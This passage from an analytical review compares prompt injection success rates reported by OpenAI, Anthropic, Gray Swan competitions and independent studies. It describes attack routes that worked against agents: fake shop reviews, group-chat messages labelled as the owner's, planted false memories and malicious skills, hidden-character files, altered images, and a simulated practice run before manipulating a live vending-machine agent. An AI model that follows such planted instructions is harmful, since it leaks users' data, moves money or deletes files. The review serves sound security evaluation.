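The last row comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) and is less certain than the others. The article dates OpenAI's figures to October 7, but OpenAI added its appendix on GPT-6 Sol on September 22. In that appendix, OpenAI reports substantial improvements over the previous generation, but if the article's figure is right, failures under indirect attack fell by only about a quarter between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. They would also be about 14 times as frequent in GPT-6 Sol as in Astra, the more expensive model of the same generation, so a rate reported only for "GPT-6" would mean little.

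An average can also hide a type of attack that works unusually well. An early version of GPT-Red found that text imitating a model's own reasoning had success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the rate for this attack is "below 10%" against GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on how far below 10% it is, an attacker who knew this technique could succeed many times more often than the 0.05% average for direct attacks.

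### What training against the examiner does to the result

OpenAI calculates the success rates of GPT-Red's attacks on environments held out of training. This guards against a model that has memorised the scenarios, but not against one that has adapted to one attacker's methods. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed the second problem with Astra by taking half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had produced no training data. It describes no such split for prompt injection.

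Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tested both copies against three attack methods that were new to them. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and in 11 of 40 against the other. PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried.

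Their explanation is that an attack tool keeps rewording any trick that works, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few ideas. The experiment is small, and the researchers chose its 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected model. GPT-Red is also a much larger project, and its self-play should penalise repetition because a defender soon learns to resist a repeated trick. But neither the number of training attacks nor their success against the old model is evidence of how the new model handles attacks based on different ideas.

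OpenAI's own figures give some evidence of such an effect. Failures in the internal indirect test fell about eighteenfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. On Gray Swan's collection of attacks, which OpenAI did not write, the estimated chance of a success within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a rate for 15 attempts moves less than a rate for one. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a fall of about 3.5 times. The Astra version in that test also had safeguards enabled, which should have helped it. Astra is clearly more robust on both measures, but it improved much more against the attacker involved in its training.

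### Tests that developers retire

Earlier system cards from OpenAI included two other prompt injection tests, "Connectors" (named after the outside services that users link to ChatGPT) and "Search and Function-Calling". OpenAI dropped both from the Astra card because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. According to the security company NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on Connectors and 0.910 on function-calling.

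The first score supports OpenAI's reason. The second leaves a 9% failure rate, so the function-calling test could still have shown whether Astra was better. Without a score for Astra on that test, readers can compare the two generations only by the results based on GPT-Red.

Anthropic has retired a test for the same reason, and says that Claude models have saturated most public prompt injection benchmarks. There is a good argument for retiring such tests, since one that every model passes gives developers nothing to work on. But the published tests are then the ones models still fail, so a developer's attack success rates can rise from one card to the next even as its models improve.

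### An agent that works unprompted

In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle recurring work across email, Slack and other services. Because such an agent reads a lot of new text without anyone asking it to, OpenAI tested the agent in its own harness as well as testing the model.

To test repeated exposure, OpenAI sent the agent 334 harmless emails and 166 attack emails in each of 100 runs. An internal version of GPT-Red wrote the attacks, which used realistic sender identities and were meant to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email based on the agent's replies and tool calls, while the agent started afresh each time. None of GPT-Red's 2,638 valid attempts across 100 chains of revisions succeeded. OpenAI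 had given the attacker descriptions of the agent's tools and its confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent must ask the user before acting.

If all 2,638 attempts were independent, the formula for a result with no successes would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.11%. But attempts within a chain are revisions of one email, so they aren't independent. Counting the 100 chains instead gives an upper limit of about 3% per chain. Both limits apply only to GPT-Red's attacks.

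Human testers found more problems. They posed as coworkers, marketplaces and other automated agents, and tried to get dots to leak data or go beyond the user's instructions. Hidden instructions and hostile attachments did not work, and every attempt to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. But in early sessions, testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, retested selected scenarios and found the problems mitigated in those scenarios. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain, but considers the launch appropriate because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and usually needed long preparation, combined with either very permissive user requests or advanced techniques across several surfaces.

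OpenAI gives no success rate for the human testers, so the two published rates for email attacks on dots are both zero, although the company knows of weaknesses that those rates do not reflect.

### Are the tests harsher than real attacks?

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests exaggerate the danger. It calls the conditions "deliberately permissive" because the attacker can tune its attacks to the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they do not know how a company has set up its agent and every failed attempt makes detection more likely.

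The argument is strongest for an attacker who must experiment openly on a single target, and weaker for one who can practise elsewhere. OpenAI demonstrated this by using GPT-Red to attack a vending machine in its office that was run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation in which it could observe the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its aims: reducing the price of an expensive item to $0.50, having the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This is a single case, and few outsiders would have such an accurate simulation, but anyone can rent the same model or install the same browser extension as the target and practise in private.

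Detection also matters less when the attempts are spread across many users. If an attacker puts one text on a public page, two hundred attempts may come from two hundred users visiting once each, and they may not notice a pattern.

In other respects the tests are milder than real attacks. Anthropic chose the scenarios, while a real attacker can look for whichever task and surface works best, and the computer-use test has only 14 scenarios to cover everything an agent might do on a desktop. The coding attacker had not practised on Opus 5. For some earlier models Anthropic also ran a live bug bounty, in which participants directly attacked the newest model at the time, but it was still setting one up when Opus 5 was released, so the card has no results from outsiders attacking that model freely. The permissive test conditions probably overstate the risk from a single hostile email to a well-protected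 agent, but a determined attacker could still succeed more often than the results show.

OpenAI notes in its paper that GPT-Red has had less training on environments that include images and on attacks that unfold over several turns. The first limit matters for agents because many browser and desktop agents work from screenshots. The 0.21% for Astra is therefore better evidence about agents that read text than about agents that view a screen, which Anthropic's computer-use and browser tests cover directly.

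### What each developer discloses

VentureBeat's February 2026 article on the Opus 4.6 card presented Anthropic as the only developer that published numbers by surface, attempt count and safeguard setting. OpenAI has since published much more. TechRepublic reported an August update with rates for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6. The Astra card followed in September, and OpenAI added results for dots at the end of that month. The two companies still publish different amounts of detail.

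| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (internal test) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Shade; professional red-teamers | GPT-Red |
| Unit | Attempts and scenarios | Queries to the model |
| Size | 40 and 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each; 129 with 10 | Not stated with the result |
| Surfaces | Coding, computer use and browser, separately | One average for all indirect attacks |
| Safeguards | Off and on | Not stated with the result |

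OpenAI's figure is an average over queries with no stated attempt budget, so readers cannot use it to work out in what share of scenarios a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. If it also averages over surfaces, it would hide any gap like the one between Opus 4.6 in a coding environment and the same model at a graphical interface. OpenAI also cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and so may differ from the values it first published.

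Other organisations have published rates for models from Google and Meta. In Anthropic's comparison on Gray Swan's attacks, Meta's Muse Spark has a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, the lowest of any non-Anthropic model. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon does better on a public tracker that Gray Swan launched later. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The article gives no prompt injection rate for xAI's Grok 4.7, which it covers only for reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. These figures allow a rough ranking, but they don't show how Google, Meta or xAI attacked their own models before release, or what those tests found.

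The tracker also lists Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, all newer than the models in the July and September results. The attack success rate in the browser without safeguards fell more than eightfold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the older figures are a poor guide to how the newer models would do on the same tests.

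## Public attack competitions and the benchmarks made from them

When Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models, each company chooses the attacker. In a public competition, anyone can attack models from several companies under the same rules, which makes the companies easier to compare. Gray Swan, the maker of the Shade attack tool, runs such competitions on its Arena website. It has built two benchmarks from the successful attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published results on the newer one.

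### From contest to benchmark

The organisers write a set of scenarios and hide the names of the models, so that participants can't favour or avoid a particular company. A participant picks a scenario and a model, writes an attack, reads the agent's response and tries again. Automatic judges decide whether the attack worked, and successes count towards cash prizes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped to analyse one of the competitions. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the main reason for using people is that real attackers keep looking for new methods and fit them to a particular target.

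Afterwards, the organisers select some of the successful attacks and replay them unchanged against each model. A replay needs no human attackers, so developers can repeat it for every new model. But "ten attempts" in a competition may mean ten drafts by a person who learns from each failure, while in a replay it presumably means ten stored texts that don't respond to what the model does.

A competition's average attack success rate also depends on which scenarios its organisers include. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition in which participants submitted attacking and defending programs instead of texts, all running on the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. In a baseline run, the organisers set one attacker against one defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios, 11 of them indirect injections. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20%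 in nine, including three in which it never succeeded.

### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

The first of Gray Swan's two benchmarks came from a competition held in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants who disagreed with an automatic judge's decision could appeal to experts at the UK and US government AI institutes. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, including repeated successes against every model for every kind of behaviour the organisers had targeted.

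Besides using indirect injection, participants in the competition could attack as the user, for example by getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Zou and colleagues call this a direct attack, and it resembles direct injection in OpenAI's sense. They report average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Both are higher than 3.4% because the researchers divided by the number of user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts.

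To build the benchmark, Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of a model and a scenario. If they included attacks on all 22 models, the benchmark could have held at most 4,840. It contains 4,700, so in nearly every scenario, at least five attacks on nearly every model must have passed the stricter judge.

Replaying the attacks against 19 models produced some of the highest attack success rates in the field. A single attack made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks the rate came close to 100% for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did no better, although neither had been in the competition. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models.

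Later in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than its rivals, but repeated attacks still often succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, compared with rates of up to 92% against models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker with 100 tries would have succeeded 99% of the time. The lower observed rate means that the model resisted almost every attack in some scenarios and was weak in others.

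In 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark, starting with Claude Sonnet 5, because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. Attacks that had beaten almost every agent rarely worked against Claude little more than a year later. This is real progress against the attacks of early 2025, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to new attacks, because the stored texts stayed the same while Anthropic kept training its models.

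### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The next competition, which supplied the scenarios described earlier, tested only indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but participants broke it in only about three times as many scenarios (all 37 in the two main rounds, compared with 13 for Opus 4.5).

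More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, and it could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The developer mattered more, and attacks succeeded clearly less often against Claude and GPT models than against most others.

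Attacks worked most often on tool-calling agents (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The researchers suspect the coding rate is low because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, which may resemble the models' safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an outlier, with a 16.2% rate in computer use.

The requirement to hide the attack lowers all of these rates, but by different proportions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the judges' criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met the criteria in 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. Counting actions alone would roughly quadruple the rate for Opus 4.5 and double the rate for Gemini. The rates without concealment are the relevant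 ones for a company worried about deleted files or stolen data, because telling the user afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

Although 464 people took part, the results reflect the skill of a much smaller group. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant wrote a template that presents the conversation to the model as a simulation. With only minor changes, it produced 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Without that participant, several models would have looked safer.

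But the uneven effort does not seem to explain the ranking of models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have higher attack success rates. A model's date of entry may matter more. Zou and colleagues warn that the late entry of OpenAI's o3 into the 2025 competition may have raised its rate, presumably because participants had already refined their attacks on other models. GPT-5.1 joined the later competition halfway through and may have had the same disadvantage.

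Successful attacks on each model continued at a roughly constant rate, which shows that the models did not become harder to attack during the competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post on Gray Swan's website, concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. That is true of the totals, but it doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because they could reuse a successful attack in other scenarios and against other models.

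Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, because participants knew more about each scenario than a real attacker usually would. But the denominator also includes beginners' failed drafts, which lowers the rates, so a skilled attacker with a finished attack could easily have a higher success rate.

### Why replayed attacks succeed more often

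For their own benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against the 13 models and two others. Attacks on the three models shown here succeeded five to six times as often as in the competition.

| Model | Success per attempt in the competition | Success in the replay | Attacks in the benchmark that came from this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% | 344 |
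| Kimi K2 with thinking | 4.8% | 30% | 211 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 44 |

The two rates differ because the replay leaves out the failed drafts, not because the models became weaker. The replay rate measures only how often an attack that has already beaten some model beats the one being tested.

How well an attack transfers to other models depends heavily on which model it beat first. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses.

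Most of the benchmark's attacks came from weak models, so its average mainly reflects attacks that robust models easily resist. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks (1.6%) came from Opus 4.5. A benchmark with equal numbers of attacks from each model would be harder for every model, especially the leading ones.

Some of the attacks were also first found against the model being tested. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, they worked again at least half the time. At least 22 of the roughly 67 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the replay must therefore have originally been found against it. Without them, its rate would fall from 2.5% to about 1.7% or less. A model released after the competition has no such attacks in the set, which gives it a small advantage over the models attacked in it.

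Replaying can also change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the competition, but in the replay Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse. One likely reason is that participants who found a weakness in Gemini's computer use could exploit it repeatedly during the competition, while the benchmark kept at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario.

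### Two versions of the newer benchmark

The benchmark in recent system cards follows the same method but uses newer attacks. Anthropic's version has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026. The scenarios involve harm that is hard to reverse, such as stolen data, deleted files and unintended payments. In its system card, Anthropic reports the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, with extended thinking turned on for every model.

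| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more robust than GPT-5.5 on this set, although OpenAI had trained it on attacks from its latest GPT-Red. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models were considerably less robust than either, so a product that switches to a cheaper model of the same generation may become much easier to attack.

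OpenAI used a larger version of the benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, with 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first quarter and April of 2026. On this version, the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 27.0%, about a third higher than in Anthropic's card, although the model name and number of attempts are the same.

The added attacks are the most obvious explanation for the higher rate. If OpenAI's set consists of Anthropic's 1,130 attacks plus 680 newer ones, and the number of scenarios grew in proportion, Sol's rate in the new scenarios would have to be about 39% to raise the average from 20% to 27%. That is plausible, since participants in April had seen what worked in the first quarter. But the two companies may also have tested different versions of Sol or used different safeguards, and it is unclear from either card whether safeguards were on.

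Astra's 8.5% rate in OpenAI's card and Opus 5's 2.0% rate in Anthropic's are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. Sol is the only model with a stated rate in both cards. Multiplying Astra's rate by the ratio of Sol's two results would put it at about 6% on Anthropic's set, but one model is a weak basis for this estimate because the newer attacks may affect other models differently. The 8.5% is also for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested Claude without them.

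The unequal safeguards probably don't explain Claude's lead in Anthropic's table. Safeguards can only have helped the other companies' models, and Opus 5's attack success rate was still a tenth of Sol's. The effect of the selection of attacks is harder to assess. Anthropic writes that "we selected" the attacks, which suggests that the company helped choose the test it reported. Selecting for transferability keeps attacks that exploit weaknesses shared by many models and discards those that work on only one. A model with weaknesses that other models don't share will therefore look more robust than it is.

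Anthropic's caveat about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a target in the competition, may also apply to related models. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. A new model could do badly because participants practised on its predecessor, even if nobody attacked the new model itself.

Anthropic's models also rank differently on the benchmark than in the company's browser test. In the browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5, but its attack success rate on the benchmark's stored attacks was less than half of Sonnet 5's. Neither test can replace the other, and a low rate on the benchmark does not show that a browser agent is safe. Security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) takes a similar view of Opus 5's result in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writing that preventing prompt injection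 is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

### How independent is Gray Swan?

Gray Swan is separate from the developers it tests, but it depends on them. When it announced a $40 million investment, Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its products and counted 11 recent system cards that cite its work. It also sells protection against the attacks it measures. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the company uses data from the Arena to train Shade and Cygnal, a product that monitors AI models and blocks harmful behaviour.

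Forbes also reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and a senior author of both competition papers, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Investing in Gray Swan*, published by Wing, one of the company's investors, describes him as chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

The developers also helped to make the tests. Anthropic, whose model came first, proposed the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues and commented on its design. Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

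These ties give Gray Swan conflicting incentives. It sells protection, so it benefits when models look vulnerable, but it also sells testing to developers and has reason not to embarrass them. The published results show no clear favouritism. OpenAI's models did worse than Claude despite Kolter's position. Meta's entry, SecAlign-70B, used a method designed to resist prompt injection, but the benchmark includes 217 attacks on it, about five times as many as on Opus 4.5. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, which leaves little room for lenient scoring. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI also hold the full data and can run the benchmark themselves.

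A developer is more likely to influence the results through the choice of scenarios and through access to the attacks. Dziemian writes that developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models so that they can train defences, while Gray Swan withholds the rest. This makes agents safer, but it also means that Anthropic received the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, which were the ones that transferred best to other models. The later benchmark has new scenarios, so the same texts should not recur, but similar techniques may. If they do, a developer whose models took part in the first competition has an advantage over one that stayed out, and part of its lower attack success rate would come from having seen the attackers' methods.

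In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena and opened its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are providing $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios appear each week until November 2.

The new competition's results may be hard to compare with the earlier ones. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public Arena offers only "guardrailed" versions of models. If that means external filters are on, the new attack success rates will include their effect, whereas Dziemian and colleagues had asked developers to switch such filters off. The attackers are also changing. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson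 said that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A lower attack success rate in the new competition could therefore be due to better models, filters that stopped the attacks, or fewer skilled participants.

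## Independent experiments with fixed attacks

Most independent researchers test agents with a fixed attack set. They install an agent much as a user would, plant hostile texts written beforehand, and count how often the agent does what the attacker wants. Many of these experiments produce much higher attack success rates than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, even though fixed attacks cannot adapt to the target and so should be weaker than the automated attackers and professional red-teamers those companies use. Much of the difference comes from how the hostile text reaches the model and what the attacker wants the agent to do.

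### Hostile reviews in an online shop

StakeBench, the shopping benchmark built by Wang and colleagues, is the clearest case of high attack success rates. They wrote nine direct and 13 indirect attack templates and adapted each to 12 product categories. They ran the resulting 264 cases three times on each of four combinations of browser agent and model, for a total of 3,168 runs. Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs and direct attacks in 76.85% to 92.28%. Press accounts give slightly different figures, above 79% for direct attacks and at most 68.16% for indirect ones, possibly from an earlier version of the paper.

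The success rates for direct attacks are poor evidence of how often attacks from hostile web pages succeed, because direct attacks alter the user's own request. Wang and colleagues included these rates only as a reference point.

The indirect rates use a strict definition of success. The agent had to complete the harmful action, for instance by posting the user's address in a public review. Merely announcing that it would cancel an order did not count. But the researchers used the default settings and added no defences.

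The averages combine attacks that nearly always worked with attacks that nearly always failed. Two of the indirect templates asked the agent to post private data, such as order details or a shipping address. Across both browser agents, these attacks succeeded in one of 144 runs with GPT-5 (0.7%) and 49 of 144 with Gemini 2.5 Flash (34%). Two other templates promoted a product the attacker preferred, and GPT-5 bought it in 130 of 144 runs (90%).

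An agent that buys the promoted product is doing something close to its job. Users in these scenarios asked the agent to consult the reviews, and in at least one template they allowed it to buy an alternative that the reviews recommended. A fake review gives the agent false information for a decision the user has delegated to it. This still harms the user, but it is more like ordinary deception than like the data theft and file deletion in many developers' scenarios.

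Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this leeway in one purchase template. The attack success rate fell from 77.78% to 65.97% when they removed the user's permission to pay with stored account details, and to 61.11% when they instead removed the time pressure from the user's request. Leeway therefore explains some of the successes, but the attack still worked more than half the time after either change.

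Small changes in wording or software had larger effects. Two templates tried to redirect the user's parcel to another address. With GPT-5 on BrowserUse, one worked in 89% of 36 runs and the other in 3%. On NanoBrowser, the more effective template worked in only 17%, with the same model and planted text.

### How the text gets in

In StakeBench, almost all the hostile text arrives through product reviews. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) compares several entry channels. The researchers installed OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, on a real server and connected it to test accounts for email and chat and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacks tried to make the agent steal wallet files, switch off the firewall, run an unknown script, forward a summary of private emails or transfer money. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they had evidence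 that the planted text had influenced the agent and that the attacker's goal had been reached. A model judged each run, and the researchers also checked sent emails, transactions and system settings where they could.

| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
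| Code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat result is mainly due to OpenClaw's design. Zhao and colleagues inspected its code and found that it passes messages from any group member to the model under the same label as the owner's messages. Tool results have a separate label. By default, any group member can address the agent, so a stranger's instruction looks to the model like a request from the owner. This is close to direct injection as Wang and colleagues define it, and the attack worked equally well on all five models. A better model is unlikely to fix the problem while the harness gives the owner and other group members the same label.

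The repository attacks bypass the model in another way. Their harmful code runs when the agent installs or imports a package, so the model may never read it. The rates are also very uncertain because there are only four cases per model. Even when all four attacks succeed, the Wilson interval for the true rate extends down to 51%.

These two channels account for 17 of the 18 successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.6, with 15 in group chats and two in repositories. The other success came through email and was the only one among 150 attacks in the remaining three channels, a rate of 0.7%. If the five channels in the table counted equally, the model's rate would be about 30%. The same experiment can therefore yield 0.7%, 10.7% or about 30% for one model, depending on how the channels are weighted.

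The email, document and tutorial cases are easier to compare because they use the same ten attack techniques and five goals. Attacks on GLM-5 still succeeded in 50% of document cases, 6% of email cases and none of the tutorial cases. The user's request may partly explain the difference. In the document cases, the user asked the agent to complete every item on a to-do list, so an extra item could look like part of the task. But the user in the tutorial cases also asked the agent to follow the steps on the page, and most models ignored the attack.

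Attack success also depends on the format of the content. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) delivered the same attacks both as plain text and inside real files such as emails, calendars and spreadsheets. An attack that relied on hidden characters never succeeded as plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs as a file. Attacks in chat messages succeeded 9.5% of the time as plain text and 1.3% as files. *BrowseSafe++* warns of the same problem with web pages.

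Images can also carry attacks. In a small experiment with GPT-5 on BrowserUse, Wang and colleagues changed only the picture of one pack of soft drinks, adding false signs of popularity. The agent's choice of that pack rose from 10% to 77% of 30 runs. A low customer rating beside the picture reduced the effect to 23%. Studies that use only written attacks do not test whether agents that view the screen are vulnerable to altered images.

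### Memory and installed skills

An agent that remembers earlier sessions can act on an attacker's planted instruction long after first reading it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the makers of StakeBench, studied this in OpenClaw. OpenClaw keeps files about what it has learned, who its owner is and how it should behave. It also has a folder of skills, which are add-ons made up of instructions and sometimes program code.

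The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as issuing mass refunds or emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger. They first planted false information or a malicious skill. Then, usually in a new session, they sent an ordinary-sounding request that relied on it. They ran each case five times and checked for real effects in Gmail, the file system and a test account at the payment company Stripe.

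| Model | Nothing planted | Malicious skill | False memory | Altered identity files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 75.4% |

The first column is a baseline without prompt injection. With nothing planted, the agent received only the final request, and the researchers counted a success if it carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation. Opus 4.6 did so in six of 60 runs. The effect of the attack is the difference between the columns, so the false memories added about 34 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5.

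These increases assume an attacker who can already message the agent or persuade its owner to install something. The researchers changed the memory and identity files by sending the agent prompts over Telegram, a channel that owners use to give it instructions, and they treated the malicious skill as already installed. With that access, they succeeded in 87.5% to 100% of their attempts to plant a false memory. The results don't show how often a hostile web page could plant the same memory.

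For skills, attack success rates depended on whether the attack was in the written instructions or in the code. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 3.3% of runs when the attack was in the skill's description, and in every run when it was hidden in a script. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused to run them, which kept its rate for scripts to 77.1%. An attack hidden in a script is malicious software rather than prompt injection, because it can work without the model reading it. The "malicious skill" rates therefore include a threat that a developer's prompt injection test would normally leave out.

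Wang, Tu and colleagues also tried several defences. On Sonnet 4.5, a security checklist cut the success rate of false memories from 89.2% to 17.5%, but malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. An instruction to protect the agent's memory and identity files reduced the share of malicious changes it accepted from 87% to 5%, averaged over the four models, but the instruction also blocked at least 86% of legitimate updates, so the agent largely stopped learning.

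Tests that reset the agent between attempts cannot detect a delayed attack of this kind. In one of OpenAI's two email tests of dots, for example, the agent started fresh on every attempt, so nothing an attacker planted could carry over to the next one.

### An experiment in which most attacks failed

Independent tests do not always produce high attack success rates. Ying and colleagues at Tencent used the company's testing tool on DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They combined 16 channels, two formats and 35 attacker goals into 1,120 cases and tried each case with 13 wordings, for a total of 14,560 runs. Tools for sending email, running commands or moving money only recorded the agent's request, so no attack could do damage.

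A program and a language model each scored every run. The program checked whether the agent had called the right tool with the right details, and the language model read the whole run.

| Judge | Full success | Partial compliance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 819 (5.6%) | 298 (2.0%) | 1,117 (7.6%) |
| Language model | 772 (5.3%) | 1,060 (7.3%) | 1,832 (12.6%) |

The judges nearly agree on the total number of full successes but differ widely on partial ones. The language model often classified the agent as influenced by the planted text even though the attack had not met its full goal. The judges also differ on full successes for individual attacks. When obfuscation disguised the hostile instruction, the program counted 13.6% of runs as full successes, while the language model counted about 9%.

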